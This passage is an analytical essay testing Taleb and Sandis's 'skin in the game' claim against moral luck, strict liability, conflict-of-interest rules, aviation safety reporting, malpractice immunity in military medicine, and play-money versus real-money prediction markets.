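Taleb and Sandis next consider moral luck, the problem of whether people deserve blame for results they did not control. Suppose two drivers are equally reckless and one of them kills a pedestrian. Taleb and Sandis attribute to the philosopher Bernard Williams the view that the driver who kills is guilty of something worse, and to Kant's followers the view that both are guilty only of reckless driving. They reject both views, arguing that anyone who drives recklessly accepts the risk of killing someone, so the lucky driver is morally as bad as the one who kills.

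Finally, they hold people responsible for risks they ought to have foreseen, even if they didn't. If one in a thousand actions of a certain kind ends in tragedy, someone who takes thousands of them can't excuse them by pointing out that each was probably harmless. They add that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be for the action to be acceptable.

This is a good answer to the banker who says after a crash that he acted on the best information he had, but it doesn't justify a rule that makes people share the harm they cause. If the two drivers are equally bad, they deserve the same punishment, yet the rule would punish only the one who hit somebody. A fine for reckless driving would treat them alike.

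Taleb and Sandis could reply that their rule requires exposure to harm, and that both drivers were equally exposed when they set out. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point in 1989 about punishing murder more severely than attempted murder. He compared the practice to a lottery in which equally guilty people run the same risk of the heavier sentence, and thought it might not be unjust.

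The better defence of punishing outcomes is practical. Suppose a reckless trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and the damages are $2 million. A fine of $200 for every reckless trip would cost drivers the same on average as full liability for deaths, but only if the police caught every trip. If they caught one in fifty, the fine would have to be $10,000. Liability for deaths avoids this problem because courts need to deal only with the trips that killed someone. This is a reason to punish outcomes when conduct is hard to observe, even though unlucky drivers deserve no more blame than lucky ones. The argument is weaker for tail events, because the outcome may not occur for decades.

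The silver rule doesn't imply that sharing a risk makes it acceptable, either. Most pedestrians would object to a speeding driver even though the driver might die in the same crash.

### Strict liability and negligence

Taleb and Sandis write that bad luck is no excuse when someone could reasonably have foreseen it. That is close to a negligence rule, which spares people who took reasonable care. Hammurabi's code imposed strict liability, which holds people responsible even if they took such care. A builder who took every precaution known in Babylon, and whose house then fell in an earthquake worse than any on record, would have been put to death under the code, though he did nothing wrong by the standard of foresight. Taleb and Sandis's moral argument therefore supports a milder rule than Hammurabi's, which they admire.

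Taleb and Sandis try to avoid the question of whether duties depend on the facts or on a person's beliefs about them. They discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in which someone goes on holiday without knowing that a person lies buried alive in the garden. Philosophers disagree about whether going is wrong. Taleb and Sandis think this dispute has little practical importance and ask instead when people are liable for choices made under uncertainty. But whether the holidaymaker should be liable depends on whether they ought to have known about the buried person, so asking about liability still raises the question of how duties depend on knowledge.

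A better defence of strict liability, which doesn't depend on blame, is that it can discourage people from doing dangerous things too often. Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule can make people careful without making them do less of a dangerous activity. Suppose a haulier earns $300 from each load of explosives. Even with every reasonable precaution, each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage, so the expected damage is $500 per trip. Under negligence, the careful haulier owes nothing and makes the trip, although it does more harm than good on average. Under strict liability, the haulier would have to pay for the damage and so gives up the trip, provided they have $50 million to lose.

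On this view, the payment is the price of a dangerous activity, and an insurer or a common fund can pay it. In the United States, for example, a tax on each dose of vaccine supports a fund that compensates injured people without proof that anyone was at fault. Fairness to victims requires someone to set the money aside, but it doesn't require the person who made the decision to suffer.

### Jobs that forbid a stake

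An American federal judge must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it, and nobody can sue the judge for damages over the ruling. The US Food and Drug Administration generally forbids staff who review medicines to own shares in drug companies. Judges and medicine reviewers can do great harm to others, yet lawmakers have deliberately kept them from having a financial interest in the result.

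Almost any stake would distort a drug reviewer's decision. Shares in the manufacturer would give the reviewer a reason to approve a bad drug, and a penalty for every death the drug caused would give them a reason to reject a good one. If a drug would kill 10 patients and save 1,000, the reviewer would be safest refusing it, because the families of the 10 could come forward but nobody could identify the 1,000 who died without it. To share all the harm, the reviewer would also have to be penalized for those 1,000 deaths.

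Taleb and Sandis could answer that such officials are part of the problem, since they complain about bureaucrats whose delayed mistakes nobody can trace back to them. Conflict-of-interest rules show only what lawmakers believe, and proving them right would require comparing judges or reviewers with and without a stake. But the example shows that a stake can create the wrong incentive, which a rule that applies regardless of context doesn't allow for.

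### Protecting people who report their own errors

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Dulles Airport outside Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which anyone in American aviation can report an error or hazard in confidence. NASA has run the system since April 1976 because it neither enforces the rules nor investigates crashes.

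In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does enforce the rules, gives up its usual penalties. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may still record a violation, but it will not fine people or suspend their licences if

1. the violation was inadvertent,
2. it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent,
3. the FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years, and
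4. the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from reports and returns the identifying slip to the reporter, who can use it to prove they filed. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight. The number of reports shows that people use the system, but NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

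Some evidence suggests that people report less when they expect to suffer for it. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 parliament responded by protecting people who report an incident within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and gross negligence, and by making it an offence to breach their confidentiality (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024).

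Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) reports that flight safety reports rose by more than 75 percent after a law gave reporters immunity. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't be credited to immunity alone. If reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the law, a 75 percent rise would still have left them an eighth below their 1996 level. In the Netherlands, by contrast, air traffic controllers' incident reports halved after the authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Schiphol airport, according to an editorial in FlightGlobal.

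Unreported near misses matter most for rare disasters, which may have few warnings. Suppose a hazard causes three near misses before it causes a crash. If crews report 60 percent of near misses, the chance that nobody reports any of the three is 6 percent. If a penalty meant to reveal hidden risks lowers reporting to 30 percent, that chance rises to 34 percent.

The usual reply is that pilots have the most skin in the game possible because they are in the aircraft. The figures partly support this, since pilots and flight attendants submitted 84 percent of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026. But controllers work on the ground, and the Dutch prosecutions deterred them from reporting.

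A stronger reply is that the FAA waives penalties only for errors that did not end in an accident. Someone whose mistake kills people can still be punished, so aviation keeps personal stakes while removing one penalty at the stage when reports are most useful.

Collecting reports also does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The American crash investigators' summary, NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), says that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there and did not take timely action. The investigators' chair told FlightGlobal that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". According to the Washington Examiner, a witness also testified that staff feared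 retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Taleb and Sandis could fairly say that the officials who ignored the warnings were not in either aircraft. Better protection for people who report would not have solved that problem, and punishing the officials might have, but it could also have made them more reluctant to collect the data.

### Patients who cannot sue

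Medicine allows a more direct test, because some American patients cannot sue their doctors. The US Military Health System covers service members, their families and retirees. Whether a patient can sue for malpractice depends on who the patient is and where the treatment took place:

| Patient | Treated on a military base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
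| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this arrangement in *Defensive Medicine* to measure how much care doctors provide mainly to avoid lawsuits. Because base hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian ones, and soldiers may differ from their relatives, they tested whether the gap between care on and off base was larger for active-duty patients than for the others. They also studied what happened when military hospitals closed (the online appendix lists 15) and patients had to go elsewhere. After a closure, patients living nearby were 23 percent less likely to receive care in any military hospital, and the treatment of active-duty patients became about 3 to 4 percent more intensive relative to that of other patients.

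The patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less hospital care overall. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, adds that they had 22 percent fewer diagnostic tests and that there was no evidence of worse results on several measures of quality, including deaths and readmissions.

The threat of a lawsuit therefore changes what doctors do, as Taleb and Sandis would expect, but here the change seems to have protected doctors more than patients. Doctors may have to defend skipping a necessary scan in court, but they don't pay for the unnecessary scans they order.

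Shifting the law towards strict liability might increase this effect. In 2002 China's Supreme People's Court moved the burden of proof in malpractice cases from patients to medical providers, so a careful doctor could lose a case for lack of good evidence. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* links this change to defensive medicine and excessive treatment in some Chinese hospitals.

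The military study is a limited test of whether sharing the loss is necessary. The patients were healthier than average, and only 0.47 percent of those admitted died within 90 days, so a small rise in deaths might escape notice. Many of the doctors were on salaries, which gave them no financial reason to order extra tests. They also still had their careers and their standing with colleagues at stake. Even when a relative wins a lawsuit over treatment on a base, the government pays the damages. The study therefore shows that the threat of a lawsuit did little good where other threats remained.

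### Forecasting without money

Taleb and Sandis would listen only to forecasters who stand to lose from being wrong. Prediction markets can be used to test this view because some use real money and others use play money. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared one of each on 208 American professional football games in the autumn of 2003. They also entered both markets' prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants:

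| Measure | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games that the market's favourite won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average probability given to the team that lost | 43.9% | 43.6% |
| Rank in the contest after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th |

The differences in accuracy between the forecasts of NewsFutures traders, who used play money, and those of people risking their own cash are far too small to matter. This is awkward for Taleb and Sandis, who condemn the kind of one-sided payoff that the NewsFutures traders had. The site gave more play money to anyone who ran low, and the richest traders could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so traders could win something without risking a loss.

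Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it can also give traders who are rich through luck or inheritance too much influence on the price. In a play-money market, traders get rich only by forecasting well. The researchers caution that football fans already follow the news closely and have little reason to misstate their views.

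Results outside football are mixed. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets in predicting box-office takings, but the sample was only 19 films. Another statistical comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate on questions outside sport. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that his own play-money market, Hypermind, beat two real-money markets by 16 and 17 percent on average across four political events of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote. This is weak evidence, because there were only four events and the owner of the winning market chose them.

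Defenders of real-money stakes cite the 2024 American election. Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied it in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using data supplied by Kalshi, a real-money exchange. On the presidential race, markets without a cap on stakes had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 (lower is better). PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252. Crane and Strumpf conclude that financial incentives make markets accurate.

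The presidential race was a single event, however. Someone who gave Donald Trump a 59 percent chance every day would have scored 0.168, and someone who gave him 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the whole gap comes from giving the eventual winner a slightly higher probability. Kalshi also beat the poll models that covered the seven closest states, but lost to one of them on 24 House races, in which traders had staked little money.

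A different measure reverses the ranking of the exchanges. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle. They counted how often each exchange's prices pointed to the right outcome. PredictIt, which had the tightest limits on stakes, did better than Kalshi (78 percent) and Polymarket (67 percent).

These comparisons show that people can forecast ordinary events well without risking their own money, if their forecasts are scored over many questions. We can learn little from the comparisons about forecasting disasters, which are too rare for scores to separate good forecasters from bad ones, whether or not the forecasters risk money.

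### What is left of the claim

Taleb and Sandis can answer most of these cases by defining a stake more broadly. They count reputation as a stake, and they require people to use their own products only "*conditionally* on being called to use them". By this definition, a judge has a stake because higher courts may overturn the ruling, a drug reviewer because they may fall ill and need the drug, and a play-money trader because other players can see the rankings. These motives are real, and some may explain why people without money at risk work carefully.

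But if every reason for doing a job well counts as skin in the game, almost everybody has it already. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman had reputations to lose as well as hundreds of millions of dollars. The claim that a stake is necessary then becomes nearly impossible to refute, and it no longer gives anyone a reason to change a contract or a law. Taleb and Sandis's remark that the risk must be "costly enough to be a disincentive" rules out this loose reading. If skin in the game instead means bearing a substantial share of the harm, the evidence does not support the claim that it is necessary everywhere.

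A narrower principle is easier to defend. People should not keep the gains from a risk while leaving the losses to others who have not agreed to it or cannot see it. This follows from the silver rule, and the agent who takes the hidden bet violates it. A judge, who gains nothing from either verdict, does not, and neither does a surgeon whose patient understands the danger and consents.

One can restore the symmetry between gains and losses by making decision-makers share the losses or by taking away their gains. Taleb proposes the second for banks that expect a rescue, arguing that bonuses and bailouts should never mix. A fixed salary is not enough by itself, because employees who would be dismissed after any small loss still have a reason to prefer rare, large ones. American federal judges, by contrast, have both a salary that Congress can't cut and a job for life.

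Taking away the gains by paying a fixed salary gives people less reason to look for good opportunities, which matters in work that depends on effort or enterprise, such as building and fund management. The case for sharing losses is strongest in such work, provided that the person controls the risk and can pay a meaningful part of the damage. Even then, the aviation evidence favours penalties for accidents, recklessness and concealment over penalties for honest mistakes that people report before anyone is hurt.
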